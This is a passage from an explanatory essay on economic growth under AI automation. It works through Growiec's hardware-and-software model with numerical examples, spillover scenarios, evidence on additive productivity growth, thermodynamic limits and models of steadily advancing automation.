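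When φ is above 1, human thought is abundant relative to machines in research, so an extra scientist adds very little and an extra instrument adds a lot. The lasting demand for human work comes from ordinary production, where knowledge and machines grow in step.

### A worked economy

A numerical example shows how far growth could depart from 2 percent. The figures below are calculations from Growiec's equations, neither his estimates nor forecasts. In the example, the economy saves 25 percent of its output, 5 percent of its machines wear out each year, and knowledge does not decay. Each dollar of machines produces 28 cents of output a year. Annual investment is therefore 7 percent of the value of the machines (0.25 × 0.28). Subtracting the 5 percent that wears out leaves growth of 2 percent, the industrial-era benchmark.

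Hardware receives 35 percent of income, which matches capital's average share in Jones and Tonetti's accounts. The elasticity of substitution between hardware and software is 0.5. This is a different elasticity from the one between people and programs, which only has to be below one here. If x is knowledge per machine and b is the productivity of research capital, both measured relative to their starting values, the two equations become:

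- Knowledge: g = 0.02 × b/x
- Machines: g = 0.07/(0.35 + 0.65/x) − 0.05

With b and x both equal to 1, each equation gives 2 percent. Suppose the productivity of research capital doubles, perhaps because robots keep laboratories running overnight. Knowledge immediately grows by 4 percent a year while machines still grow by 2 percent, and output, which depends on both, grows by 3.3 percent. Knowledge per machine therefore rises until it is about 27 percent higher. At x = 1.274, the first equation (0.04/1.274) and the second (0.07/0.860 − 0.05) both give 3.14 percent. Half of the adjustment takes between eight and nine years.

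| Productivity of research capital | Knowledge per machine (start = 1) | Long-run growth (percent a year) | Labour share (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.83 | 1.2 | 69 |
| Unchanged | 1.00 | 2.0 | 65 |
| Double | 1.27 | 3.1 | 59 |
| Tenfold | 2.83 | 7.1 | 40 |
| Hundredfold | 15.5 | 12.9 | 11 |

Growth rises less than proportionally because knowledge can get ahead of machines only up to a point. Each extra discovery adds less to output when there are relatively few machines to apply it. The labour share falls for the same reason, since human thought that draws on more knowledge is less scarce compared with machines and so earns a smaller part of income. Faster growth in this economy therefore comes with a lower labour share, although wages grow as fast as output once the share has settled.

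Research capital could also contribute more without any technical improvement. Growiec fixes the fraction of machines used in research, but doubling that fraction would have the same effect on discovery as doubling the productivity of those machines. If research used 3 percent of all machines, for example, a society could double its research capital by moving about 3 percent of its production machines into research. This small loss to production would add a percentage point to annual growth, so by fixing the fraction, the model probably understates how much a society can choose its growth rate.

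A higher saving rate also raises long-run growth here, because investment helps equip laboratories. In the standard growth model, more saving makes an economy richer but doesn't change its long-run growth rate, which depends only on technical progress. If the economy growing at 2 percent changes its saving rate to 20 percent, its long-run growth falls to about 1.6 percent. At a saving rate of 30 percent, growth rises to 2.4 percent.

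Knowledge decay slows growth but does not necessarily end it. If 1 percent of knowledge disappeared each year, the same economy would grow by 1.3 percent instead of 2 percent. Growth would stop only if decay reached about 3.2 percent a year. Growiec considers the actual rate of decay close to zero, in which case decay would matter little as long as φ is at least 1.

### Full automation as a ceiling

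No improvement in research can raise growth under partial automation above a certain rate. Output per machine increases with the supply of software, but machines are essential, so it can never exceed the amount a machine would produce with unlimited software. Growiec writes that maximum as αa_K. Under full automation, software grows along with the stock of computers and stops limiting production. Output per machine then approaches the maximum, and growth approaches

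g = s × α × a_K − δ.

The capital equation is the same under partial automation, but output per machine stays below αa_K because knowledge per machine settles at a finite level. Growth is therefore slower than under full automation, as long as the saving rate, machine lifetime and production function are the same in both cases. This holds for every value of φ that gives constant growth in this model.

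In the worked economy, a dollar of machines with unlimited software would produce 80 cents of output a year (0.28/0.35). Under full automation, growth would be 0.25 × 0.80 − 0.05, or 15 percent a year, and the labour share would fall towards zero. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would be enough to make growth much faster and lower the labour share, even if people still did the research.

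The height of the ceiling depends heavily on how easily hardware and software can replace each other. In their study of American hardware and software, Growiec and colleagues chose an elasticity of 0.83 to fit the data, and they put the usual estimate for capital and labour at about 0.6. The next table applies these two values and two lower ones to the same economy, with φ above 1.

| Elasticity between hardware and software | Growth if research capital is twice as productive | Growth if it is ten times as productive | Growth under full automation |
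|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 7.1 | 15.0 |
| 0.6 | 3.1 | 7.4 | 28.8 |
| 0.83 | 3.2 | 7.7 | more than 1,300 |

An annual growth rate of 1,300 percent is not a credible prediction. It comes from taking a formula fitted to small changes in ordinary economies and applying it to an economy with unlimited software, where land, energy or construction time would presumably limit output first. The last column does show that the full-automation rate is very hard to know, since an elasticity of 0.3 gives a rate only three times the industrial one.

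The columns for partial automation are much less sensitive. Doubling the productivity of research capital adds just over one percentage point to growth in every row, because the economy stays close to its starting point, where all four versions fit the same figures. A moderate increase in growth under partial automation is therefore easier to calculate with some confidence than the maximum growth rate. With an elasticity of 0.3, though, a tenfold increase in that productivity brings growth to 5.6 percent, so close to the maximum that full automation would add little.

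### The second ceiling when φ equals 1

At φ = 1, research software no longer outgrows research hardware, and both remain scarce. The equation for machines is unchanged, but the one for knowledge becomes

g = Φ(αK/A, γhN) − ω.

Better-equipped laboratories raise the first term inside the brackets. The second term depends on the number of people, their skill, and how much programs help them. Even with unlimited research machines, knowledge could grow no faster than γ × b_N × hN − ω, where b_N is the number of discoveries per unit of research software when hardware is more than sufficient. The supply of human thought therefore sets a second limit on the growth of knowledge, which can be far below the limit under full automation.

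Suppose research has a hardware share of 35 percent and an elasticity of 0.5, the same as production, and the economy again starts at 2 percent growth. Doubling the productivity of research capital now raises growth to 2.4 percent instead of 3.1. A tenfold improvement raises it to 2.9 percent instead of 7.1, and no improvement can raise it above 0.02/0.65, or about 3.1 percent. Across that range, the labour share falls only from 65 to about 60 percent.

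In this case, people influence growth more than machines do. Doubling the number of workers, or their skill, raises growth to 3.5 percent. When φ is above 1, doubling human thought has the same effect as doubling the productivity of research capital, because the growth rate depends only on their product. With half as many people, the economy would grow by 1.2 percent a year when φ is above 1 and by 1.1 percent when φ equals 1.

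A weakness of both scenarios is that they permanently tie the growth rate to the number of people. The American workforce became many times larger and far better educated after 1870, yet growth stayed close to 2 percent. Other forces may have offset the gain, but there is no obvious sign in the record that doubling the supply of human thought permanently adds a percentage point or more to growth.

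The boundary between the two scenarios is also less sharp in practice than in the equations. With φ above 1, research software outgrows research hardware by (φ − 1) × g a year. If φ were 1.1 and growth 2 percent, software would grow 0.2 percentage points faster and take about 350 years to double relative to hardware. For centuries, such an economy would behave almost as if φ were 1, with human thought still limiting research. At φ = 2 and the same growth rate, the doubling would take about 35 years.

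### Comparison with the industrial era

Growiec's comparisons with the industrial era are inconsistent. In *Industry 4.0?* he finds "no clear indication" in either scenario that growth would be faster or slower than in the industrial era. In the summary of results a page later, he writes that without full automation "there is no growth acceleration", and in the discussion of technologies he calls acceleration impossible. Growiec and colleagues take a position in between in their 2024 paper, with long-run growth similar to today's 2 to 3 percent a year "or is mildly larger".

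The equations support the first statement. They do not tie the growth rate to 2 percent. The rate depends on saving, the lifetime of machines, the productivity of research capital and the supply of human thought, and in the worked economy it ranges from 1.2 to 12.9 percent when just one of these changes. The claim that growth does not accelerate is correct in the narrow sense that the rate eventually stays constant, and growth does remain below the full-automation rate. But a constant rate can be higher than the one before it, so "impossible" is too strong.

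Automation itself should, if anything, raise the growth rate. Growiec uses the same equations for partial automation and for no automation, and mainly γ differs between them. It rises under partial automation because people concentrate on the tasks left to them, so each hour of human thought supports more production. Doubling γ has the same effect as doubling the number of people, so with φ above 1 it would raise growth in the worked example from 2 to 3.1 percent. A slowdown would need another cause, such as lower saving, a shrinking population or less productive laboratories.

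The 2 to 3 percent range is for growth in total world output, which includes population growth. The model holds population constant, so 3 percent growth would raise income per person 1.5 times as fast as in the industrial era. In Growiec (2026), *Economics of Transformative AI*, the possible futures still range from stagnation to ever-faster growth, and full automation is the decisive factor.

Any constant growth in these scenarios requires φ to be at least 1, and Growiec thinks digital technology raises φ. Search engines and digitised journals make existing results easier to find, fast networks let distant teams work together, and software can connect fields that no single specialist could master. He accepts that particular lines of research run into physical limits, such as the limit on the number of transistors on a chip, but he regards these limits as a general feature of research that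 the digital era has not made worse.

The argument is persuasive about the direction of change but doesn't establish how large the change would be. If φ rose from 0 to 0.5, knowledge would aid research much more, but the growth rate would still decline.

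## When knowledge aids research less: slowing growth or stagnation

If φ is below 1, yearly discoveries rise by a smaller proportion than the stock of knowledge. With φ at 0.5, a stock four times as large only doubles the yearly discoveries of the same researchers, so the stock's growth rate halves. *Industry 4.0?* has two scenarios for φ below 1 under partial automation. In one, knowledge lasts forever, and in the other, some of it decays. Growth slows in both, and with decay it eventually stops.

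### Why growth slows without stopping

When φ is below 1, machines eventually become abundant in research, because the number of machines rises with output while research software rises only with Aᵠ. Human thought is then the bottleneck, and the equation for new knowledge shrinks to

dA/dt = c × Aᵠ.

The constant c combines the number of people, their skill, the help they get from programs and the discoveries each unit of research software yields. Dividing by A gives a growth rate of c × Aᵠ⁻¹, which falls as knowledge accumulates because the exponent φ − 1 is negative.

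The path over time follows from looking at A¹⁻ᵠ instead of A. By the chain rule, A¹⁻ᵠ changes at a rate of (1 − φ) × A⁻ᵠ × dA/dt. Substituting c × Aᵠ for dA/dt cancels the powers of A and leaves (1 − φ) × c, which is constant, so A¹⁻ᵠ rises in a straight line. If knowledge equals 1 today and grows at an initial rate g₀, then after t years:

- Knowledge: A = (1 + (1 − φ) × g₀ × t)^(1/(1 − φ))
- Growth rate: g = g₀ / (1 + (1 − φ) × g₀ × t)

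Knowledge grows without limit as a power of time, but its growth rate falls towards zero. The table applies these formulas to an economy with a constant research workforce and initial growth of 2 percent.

| φ | Growth after 50 years (percent) | After 100 years | After 200 years | Knowledge after 100 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 4.0 |
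| 0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| −2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 1.9 |

The value of φ strongly affects how much growth slows within a lifetime. The growth rate takes a century to halve when φ is 0.5, but only 17 years when φ is −2. With φ at −2, knowledge takes 117 years to double and more than 900 further years to double again.

A single wave of automation only delays the slowdown. Suppose new software doubles what each hour of human thought achieves in research, so that growth jumps from 2 to 4 percent. With φ at 0.5, growth falls back to 2 percent after 50 years and to 0.8 percent after 200, compared with 0.7 percent without the software. People are permanently richer, but the growth rate ends up almost the same. Automation that kept advancing could repeat the boost, a possibility discussed in a later section.

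These figures assume that human thought is the only bottleneck from the start and that output rises in step with knowledge. In the previous section's example, where φ was 1, machines also limited research at the start. Including that limit here raises output growth after 50 years to about 1.6 percent when φ is 0.5 and 0.7 percent when φ is −2. Growth slows less at first because machines are still becoming more plentiful, which eases one of the two bottlenecks.

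Growiec concludes that the labour share would rise towards 100 percent in this scenario. That is correct for research, but his capital equation gives a different result for ordinary production. As growth fades, investment only has to replace the machines that wear out. In the worked economy, with 25 percent saving and 5 percent wear, this happens when a dollar of machines produces 20 cents of output a year, down from 28. Machines are then more plentiful relative to knowledge but still scarce enough to earn an income, so the labour share rises from 65 percent and levels off at 75 percent.

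### Why decay leads to a fixed level

With decay, the growth rate of knowledge is c × Aᵠ⁻¹ − ω. The first term shrinks as knowledge accumulates and the second does not. Growth stops when they are equal, at

A = (c/ω)^(1/(1 − φ)).

Beyond that level, society would lose more knowledge each year than its researchers could add, so the stock would fall back.

If knowledge decays by 0.5 percent a year and still grows by 2 percent after those losses, researchers must be adding 2.5 percent a year, five times the loss. Knowledge can therefore rise until A¹⁻ᵠ is five times today's value. That limit is 25 times today's knowledge (5 squared) if φ is 0.5, and about 1.7 times (the cube root of 5) if φ is −2.

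| Decay (percent a year) | Final knowledge if φ = 0.5 (today = 1) | If φ = 0 | If φ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 5 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 441 | 21 | 2.8 |
| 0.01 | about 40,000 | 201 | 5.9 |

These levels are again calculated as if human thought were the only bottleneck. Adding machines back into research as before changes the first row to about 54 for φ = 0.5 and 1.9 for φ = −2.

The approach to the ceiling can be very slow. At φ = 0.5 and 0.5 percent decay, growth after 50 years is 1.2 percent, close to the 1.3 percent without decay, and after 200 years it is still almost 0.5 percent. At φ = −2, decay lowers growth after 50 years from 0.5 to 0.3 percent, and after 200 years growth has practically ended. If decay is as close to zero as Growiec thinks, a complete halt is far off and the slowdown before it matters far more.

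### How much depends on population

Both scenarios hold population constant. If the number of researchers grows by n percent a year, each year's discoveries grow too, and this can offset the falling contribution of knowledge. The growth rate is now proportional to N × Aᵠ⁻¹, which stays constant if knowledge grows at

g = n/(1 − φ).

This is the long-run rate of semi-endogenous growth. If the number of researchers increases by 1 percent a year, growth settles at 2 percent when φ is 0.5, 1 percent when φ is 0 and a third of a percent when φ is −2. To hold growth at 2 percent, research would have to expand by 1, 2 or 6 percent a year, respectively.

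The number of researchers grew during the industrial era, by nearly 5 percent a year from 1950 to 1993 in Charles Jones's accounts, so steady economic growth over that period is compatible with a φ well below 1.

Population may also explain the longer record of growth. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that world output accelerated over the past 10,000 years, but income per person at the frontier has grown at a constant rate for the last 150. Davidson explains both trends by combining growth theory with the demographic transition, the shift to smaller families as countries become richer. Before that shift, extra output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Afterwards, higher incomes no longer led to more people.

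A shrinking population is worse for growth than a constant one. Charles Jones worked through this case in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022) and called the outcome an "Empty Planet", in which living standards stop rising while the population gradually disappears. Suppose the number of researchers falls by 1 percent a year. All future research then adds up to only what today's workforce would do in 100 years. Knowledge therefore never exceeds the levels in the last column of the first table, which are 4 times today's level when φ is 0.5 and 1.9 times when φ is −2. Even when φ is 1, knowledge never exceeds 7.4 times its present level. If the decline is half a percent a year, the limits are 9 times for φ = 0.5 and 2.4 times for φ = −2.

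Society must also keep assigning people to research. Growiec fixes the share of people who do it, but Groth, Koch and Steger (2009), in *When economic growth is less than exponential*, let a planner choose that share. With a constant population and φ below 1, a planner who gives less weight to future generations eventually moves everyone into production, because the return on research falls until it no longer justifies the wait. Growth then ends even without decay. If the planner weighs all generations equally, research can continue forever. Growth also continues under a planner who discounts the future if people learn by producing, because knowledge then requires no extra resources.

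### Between exponential growth and stagnation

Groth and colleagues object to treating every long-run growth rate of zero as stagnation, as economists often do, because this groups together very different futures. They propose a single measure to distinguish them, the damping coefficient. In what they call regular growth, the growth rate falls each year by a percentage equal to the damping coefficient times the growth rate. If the coefficient is 0.5 and growth is 2 percent, the growth rate falls by 1 percent of itself in a year, from 2 percent to 1.98 percent.

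| Damping coefficient | Path of the economy |
|---|---|
| 0 | Exponential growth at a constant rate |
| Between 0 and 1 | Yearly gains increase, but more slowly than the total |
| 1 | The same gain every year |
| Above 1 | Yearly gains shrink but never reach zero |
| Infinite | Stagnation |

In Growiec's scenario without decay, the damping coefficient of knowledge is 1 − φ. If φ = 0.5, a person would see living standards rise by a larger amount each year of their life, even as the growth rate fell.

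Groth and colleagues fitted their formula to income per person in a sample of rich countries after the Second World War. The damping coefficients ranged from 0.17 for the United Kingdom, which grew by 2.3 percent in 1951, to 1.43 for Germany, which grew by 12.4 percent. These values imply that fifty years later growth would be about 1.9 percent in the United Kingdom and 1.3 percent in Germany. The formula fit remarkably well, but they do not claim that it is better than the usual explanation, in which countries such as Germany grew fast while recovering and then approached a constant rate. For several decades, a growth rate falling towards 2 percent looks much like one falling towards zero.

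### Has productivity grown by addition?

Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that productivity has never grown exponentially for long. If American TFP is set to 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.0245 every year since. That was 2.45 percent growth at first, but only half that rate once TFP had doubled around 1988, and about 0.9 percent now. On this view, the productivity slowdown that has puzzled economists since the 1970s occurs because a constant yearly increase is a shrinking percentage of a rising level.

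Philippon tests linear and exponential growth mainly by forecasting, because both models fit past data deceptively well. He fits a straight line and an exponential curve to American TFP from 1947 to 1983 and uses each to predict TFP up to 2019. The line comes close, but the curve ends far too high. He repeats the test with rolling ten-year forecasts for 23 countries from 1890 to 2019. The line does better in every country, and the exponential model's average errors are 30 to 60 percent larger.

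In this account, the yearly gains in output per hour still increase, because higher TFP makes it worthwhile to install more machines per worker. With a capital share of 0.3, output per hour grows about 1.4 times as fast as TFP, but its growth rate still falls. Assuming a constant population, Philippon forecasts that American output will rise 59 percent from 2020 to 2060 if TFP growth is additive, or about 1.2 percent a year, and will double if it is exponential.

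If a constant research effort adds the same amount each year, existing knowledge neither helps nor hinders discovery, so φ = 0. A better microscope may help chemists find a new drug, but growth becomes exponential only if the drug then helps somebody build a better microscope. Philippon also asks what would have happened if the productivity boom of the 1930s had come 20 years earlier. American output today would be twice as high under exponential growth, but about 15 percent higher under additive growth, which he finds much easier to believe.

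An early criticism, made in the LessWrong post *Report likelihood ratios*, was that Philippon never reports how probable the data are under each model, which is the standard way to compare two hypotheses. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) make such a comparison in *Is Growth Additive?* (this is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve Board, not Charles Jones). They start by giving the exponential model a 90 percent chance of being right, then update that probability using American data from 1890 to 2022. It hardly changes until about 1970, but by the end of the sample the weight on the additive model is close to 100 percent. The additive model's average squared error in ten-year forecasts is also less than half that of the exponential model.

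That result compares only two models, and both may be wrong. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reject a path that curves upwards more gently than an exponential, which is what a φ of 0.5 with a constant research workforce produces. In their February draft, they reported strong evidence for additive growth across many countries. In the later version for the National Bureau of Economic Research, they make the strong claim only for the United States, where they call growth "conditionally additive", while other countries' figures are only consistent with that pattern.

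Jones and colleagues infer that φ is close to zero, but this follows only if the number of researchers was constant, and it rose many times over. If far more researchers add the same amount to productivity each year, each of them adds less, and φ must be below zero unless extra researchers mostly duplicate one another's work. Philippon recognises that a growing research effort should have made the yearly gains larger, but replies that all growth models share this difficulty. He suggests that the extra effort may go into a wider variety of products instead of higher productivity. If φ is negative, yearly gains would start to shrink once research stopped expanding, and the straight line would overestimate future productivity.

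The opposite objection is that, over the long historical record, TFP in the leading economies has plainly risen faster than a single straight line. Philippon therefore uses several lines, with breaks around 1650 and 1830 in Britain and around 1930 in the United States. He links the later breaks to new general-purpose technologies, above all electricity, whose full effect came decades after its invention. The 2022 Roots of Progress blog post *Is growth linear, not exponential?* accepts the evidence for recent decades but finds the breaks unsatisfying because the theory doesn't explain their timing or size. Philippon suggests that a break has a 0.5 to 1 percent chance of occurring each year. Breaks at a constant average rate would produce the acceleration seen over many centuries only if they also became larger.

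Breaks also undermine the prediction that growth fades to zero. In Philippon's extended model, each break sets the new yearly gain at a percentage of the TFP already reached, about 0.8 percent in 1830 and 3.3 percent in the 1930s. If a break like the 1930s one came every hundred years, output per hour would grow by about 2.1 percent a year on average, slightly above the industrial-era benchmark. With breaks like the 1830 one, the average would be 0.9 percent. Three breaks in almost four centuries are too few to tell which average is more likely.

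## When spillovers also make research machines more productive: faster growth without full automation

Growth fades if knowledge helps research too little, but if it helps a great deal, the outcome depends on which research inputs it improves. *Industry 4.0?* makes two main changes to an earlier model by Growiec. It adds knowledge decay, and it has knowledge improve only the software used in research. In the earlier model, knowledge multiplies the whole output of research, so machines such as telescopes and gene sequencers also become more productive as knowledge accumulates. Because knowledge improves these machines too, an economy that never automates every task can eventually grow as fast as one that does.

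### One term in two places

Leaving out decay, the earlier model's equation for new knowledge in the long run is

dA/dt = Aᶿ × Φ(αK, γAhN).

The exponent θ measures spillovers. The function Φ has constant returns to scale, so doubling both inputs doubles the discoveries. Multiplying the result by Aᶿ therefore has the same effect as multiplying each input by Aᶿ:

Aᶿ × Φ(αK, γAhN) = Φ(Aᶿ × αK, A¹⁺ᶿ × γhN).

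The software term is the same as in the later model if φ equals 1 + θ. The neutral exponent is therefore 0 for θ in the earlier model and 1 for φ in the later one, and a "positive" spillover is any value above that. The earlier model also multiplies research machines by Aᶿ, which the later model does not. If θ is 0.5 and knowledge quadruples, research software becomes eight times as effective in both models, but each research machine becomes twice as productive only in the earlier one.

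| Spillovers | Knowledge improves research software only | Knowledge improves all research inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Below neutral (φ < 1, θ < 0) | Growth fades | Growth fades |
| Neutral (φ = 1, θ = 0) | Constant growth below the full-automation rate | The same |
| Positive (φ > 1, θ > 0) | Constant growth below the full-automation rate | Growth rises to the full-automation rate |

### Why growth reaches the full-automation rate

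Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate of knowledge, Aᶿ × Φ(αK/A, γhN). If machines and knowledge grew at the same rate, as they do in the later model, Φ would stay constant, but with θ above 0, Aᶿ would keep rising. Knowledge would then grow faster and faster and could not keep matching the growth of machines, so it must outgrow them.

As it does, machines become the bottleneck in research, and the equation shrinks to

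dA/dt = c × Aᶿ × K,

where c is a constant. The growth rate of knowledge is now c × K × Aᶿ⁻¹. For θ between 0 and 1, this rate settles down only when knowledge grows 1/(1 − θ) times as fast as machines, or twice as fast if θ is 0.5.

The same thing happens in ordinary production. People still perform essential cognitive tasks, but each hour of their thought draws on a stock of knowledge that grows faster than the number of machines, so human thought stops being scarce. Output per machine rises towards its maximum, αa_K, and growth approaches sαa_K − δ, the rate under full automation. This long-run rate doesn't depend on the number of people, and it is the same for any θ above 0. The size of θ affects only how soon the economy gets there. Even if θ is 1 or more, so that the growth rate of knowledge rises without limit, the number of machines still limits output.

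This result qualifies a claim in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which uses the hardware and software framework to study growth and existential risk. The claim is that growth can accelerate by an order of magnitude only if machines fully automate either production or research. It relies on the study's "canonical case", in which the ratio of machines to knowledge and people settles at a positive constant. When knowledge also improves research machines and spillovers are positive, that ratio falls towards zero instead.

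### From 2 percent to 15

In the numerical economy used earlier, growth was 2 percent under partial automation with φ above 1, and 15 percent under full automation. Moving the spillover term so that it multiplies machines as well turns the knowledge equation into

g = 0.02 × Aᶿ/x,

where x is again knowledge per machine and A starts at 1. The equation for machines stays the same. Long-run growth is now 15 percent for every positive θ.

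Growth can take a very long time to approach its long-run rate. Solving the two equations year by year with θ at 0.5 gives output growth of 3.0 percent after 50 years, 5.7 percent after 100 and about 13 percent after 150. With θ at 0.1, growth is only 2.7 percent after 200 years and takes about 700 years to reach 10 percent. Two economies with the same long-run growth rate of 15 percent can therefore grow at very different rates for centuries.

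Workers fare worse in this model than in the later one, where wages grow as fast as output. Human thought becomes increasingly abundant relative to machines, so its share of income shrinks. At θ = 0.5, the labour share falls from 65 percent to 50 percent after a century and to about 15 percent after 150 years. Wages rise more than a thousandfold before they stop growing, and with a higher exponent they would eventually fall. These figures depend on the assumed elasticity of 0.5 between hardware and software, but the labour share tends to zero for any elasticity below one, even though people remain essential to production.

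### Research without machines

The acceleration requires machines in research. Without them, growth fades at any exponent in the later model, because research relies on a fixed number of human researchers. Here, knowledge multiplies those researchers' productivity by Aᶿ, so yearly discoveries are proportional to Aᶿ. The growth rate of knowledge is then proportional to Aᶿ⁻¹, which falls as A grows if θ is below 1. Removing research capital therefore raises the exponent needed for lasting exponential growth from 0 to 1.

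At θ = 0.5, if knowledge initially grows by 2 percent a year in both versions, after a century it grows by 1 percent a year without research machines and by 6.4 percent with them. At θ = 1, growth without research machines stays constant, at a rate that depends on the number of researchers. Above 1, knowledge growth accelerates without limit, and output growth again rises to the full-automation rate.

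Growiec (2022), in *R&D Capital*, shows that research machines can sustain balanced growth without population growth, even when research has decreasing returns. *The Role of R&D Factors in Economic Growth* (2024), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, finds that research inputs other than labour have grown much faster than the research workforce. It attributes at least 77 percent of the growth in ideas since the early 1960s to these other inputs. They include more than machines, and the estimate assumes a particular form for the production of ideas. Even so, models with researchers as the only input leave out much of how research has expanded.

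### Machines that improve without limit

In the model so far, knowledge improves machines only in research. Suppose it also raised α, the amount of physical action (hardware) that each machine supplies in ordinary production, and continued to do so indefinitely. The full-automation rate, sαa_K − δ, would then rise with α and would no longer be a fixed ceiling. In the numerical economy, doubling α would raise the ceiling from 15 to 35 percent a year (0.25 × 1.60 − 0.05), and a tenfold increase would raise it to 195 percent.

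With positive spillovers in research, actual growth would keep following the rising ceiling upward and become explosive under partial automation. At the neutral exponent, growth would not explode however efficient the machines became, because the supply of human thought would still limit discovery. An explosion without full automation therefore requires both positive spillovers and endless physical improvement.

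### The objection from thermodynamics

Growiec now rejects both kinds of unlimited machine improvement, and says this is why he moved the spillover term. He interprets technical progress in hardware as getting more action out of the same energy. Thermodynamics limits such gains, since no machine can deliver more useful work than the energy it takes in. In long-run growth theory, however, knowledge can rise without limit, so a factor of Aᶿ on research machines would eventually exceed any physical bound.

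He cites *The physical limits to economic growth by R&D funded innovation*, in which Beaudreau and Lightfoot (2015) calculate upper bounds on the growth that better energy efficiency can provide, both for individual energy sectors and for the world. They conclude that once physical conditions limit growth through innovation, an economy can speed up growth only by increasing its energy consumption faster.

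The objection is correct about the infinitely long run. If research machines can improve only so far, Aᶿ eventually stops rising and the economy returns to a constant growth rate, which is below the ceiling but can still be well above 2 percent.

*Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* gives a rough idea of how much energy efficiency could still improve. About two thirds of all the energy people use is wasted, and current solar cells convert around 20 percent of the light they receive, against an absolute limit of around 70 percent. Eliminating all waste is impossible, but on these figures efficiency could rise roughly threefold at most.

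Suppose research machines in the numerical economy improve with θ at 0.5 until they are three times as productive, and then stop improving. Growth rises from 2 to 4 percent over about 75 years and stays there, because research software continues to outgrow the machines. If production machines also became three times as effective, long-run growth would be 5.2 percent. The permanent rise to 4 percent depends on software spillovers staying above neutral. With φ at exactly 1, tripling the productivity of research machines raises growth to only 2.6 percent, and with φ below 1 the effect on growth eventually disappears.

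A gain of that size could also take a long time to use up. World output per unit of energy rose by 1.2 percent a year from 1965 to 2020, according to *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025). At that pace, it would triple in about 90 years. The comparison is loose, because output per unit of energy also rises when people spend more on things that need little energy. In one of the paper's examples, television lets a single basketball court entertain far more people without any physical change to the court.

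### Energy use and better instruments

The thermodynamic argument is in some tension with the rest of Growiec's framework. In their 2024 paper, Growiec and colleagues treat energy and raw materials as free and unlimited, or at least cheap enough never to become a bottleneck. If energy is free, a machine can perform more physical action by using more of it, even if its efficiency is limited, though speed, heat and the strength of materials might still constrain it. *Industry 4.0?* itself notes that industry has largely exhausted the gains from running machines faster, which is probably a better argument against endless hardware improvement than the limit on energy efficiency alone.

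If energy is scarce, however, full automation faces the same problem. Murphy argues in *Limits to economic growth* that fundamental physical limits may soon end economic expansion. One limit is waste heat, since nearly all the energy people use ends up warming the Earth. Abbot and Malani calculate that if energy use kept growing by 2.3 percent a year, waste heat would set off a runaway greenhouse effect in about 300 years. With 15 percent growth, their formula gives about 50 years. If machines multiplied at the full-automation rate and each used as much energy as today, growth could not continue on Earth for long unless power use moved into space. Thermodynamics therefore gives no special reason to accept 15 percent growth from full automation but reject it from better research machines.

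Research instruments can also improve in ways that have little to do with energy. In their study of American patents, Growiec and colleagues contrast Ptolemy's astrolabe and Galileo's telescope with the Very Large Telescope in Chile and call the difference in usefulness breathtaking. A modern telescope is better mainly because it collects more light and records it more precisely, regardless of how much energy it uses. These improvements also have limits, since a detector cannot record more light than reaches it. But the limits differ between instruments, and researchers can invent new kinds of instrument.

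Growiec (2025) offers a possible answer in *Hardware, Software, and the Future*, which describes new technologies as information rather than objects, so that all technical progress improves software. A better telescope design would then count as better software. But in his model, more software no longer helps once machines limit research, while a new design that lets an equally expensive telescope see ten times as many galaxies would plainly speed up discovery. Whether or not we call it software, the design makes a given amount of research capital more productive.

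The American data favour Growiec's revision on the question of whether research capital has become steadily more productive. In the patent study's preferred estimates, the productivity of research labour rose by about 1.1 percent a year, while that of research capital had no steady upward trend. Capital's productivity fell until the early 1980s, rose markedly while universities and laboratories adopted computers, and stopped rising around the time of the 2008 financial crisis. The study rejects the hypothesis that the two inputs improved at the same rate. One period of improvement in half a century is limited evidence about the long run, but the record looks more like occasional, bounded improvement in research machines than productivity that rises with every addition to knowledge.

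## When automation keeps advancing: slow acceleration over decades

In Growiec's scenarios for partial automation, people keep a fixed set of essential tasks. In American private business, however, people's share of tasks fell from 67 percent in 1950 to 19 percent in 2023, by Jones and Tonetti's count. If that share keeps falling, the human bottleneck keeps shrinking, even if it never disappears. Growth can then stay steady for a very long time, or speed up, even at values of φ that would otherwise bring a slowdown.

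### Steady growth from a shrinking list of human tasks

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), treat AI as the latest stage in at least 200 years of automation, from the spinning jenny through steam and electricity to computer chips. They ask how so much automation could occur while the growth rate and capital's share of income stayed nearly constant for most of the twentieth century.

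In their model, machines become able to do more tasks at a pace set by assumption, but neither people nor machines get better at any individual task. A machine that can do a task is clearly cheaper than a worker, so automating the task raises output at once. In Jones and Tonetti's accounts of the past, by contrast, firms switch to machines when the two costs are equal, and the gains come later.

Suppose machines take over half of the tasks that people still do. The same workers are then spread over half as many tasks, so labour per task doubles. With fewer scarce tasks holding back the rest, the contribution of human work rises by another 35 percent if the elasticity of substitution across tasks (σ) is 0.3. Together, the two effects multiply that contribution by 2.7. The gain is the same whether people's share of tasks falls from 20 to 10 percent or from 2 to 1 percent.

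Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines take over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks in the United States each year, which halves those tasks about every 41 years. At that pace, output would grow 2.4 percent a year. The stock of machines would grow at the same rate because society invests a constant share of output, and capital's share of income would also stay constant. An economy could therefore keep growing slightly faster than the industrial-era benchmark with a constant population and with people always doing some of the work. If machines took over only 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, growth would be 1.4 percent.

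In *What if we could automate invention?*, Clancy (2026) explains the model to a general audience. He asks whether growth could follow a path between slowing to a halt, as discoveries get harder and populations stop growing, and a singularity in which machines do all the inventing. Steady automation is one such path, but the model doesn't explain why the pace of automation should stay steady.

In a 2024 model, as Jones and Tonetti describe it, Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu let machines improve at the tasks they already do and made automation itself a result of innovation. Better machines lower the capital share, and wider automation raises it. When the two effects cancel out, growth is constant even though people still do many of the tasks. Jones and Liu assume that people are equally productive at every task and never improve.

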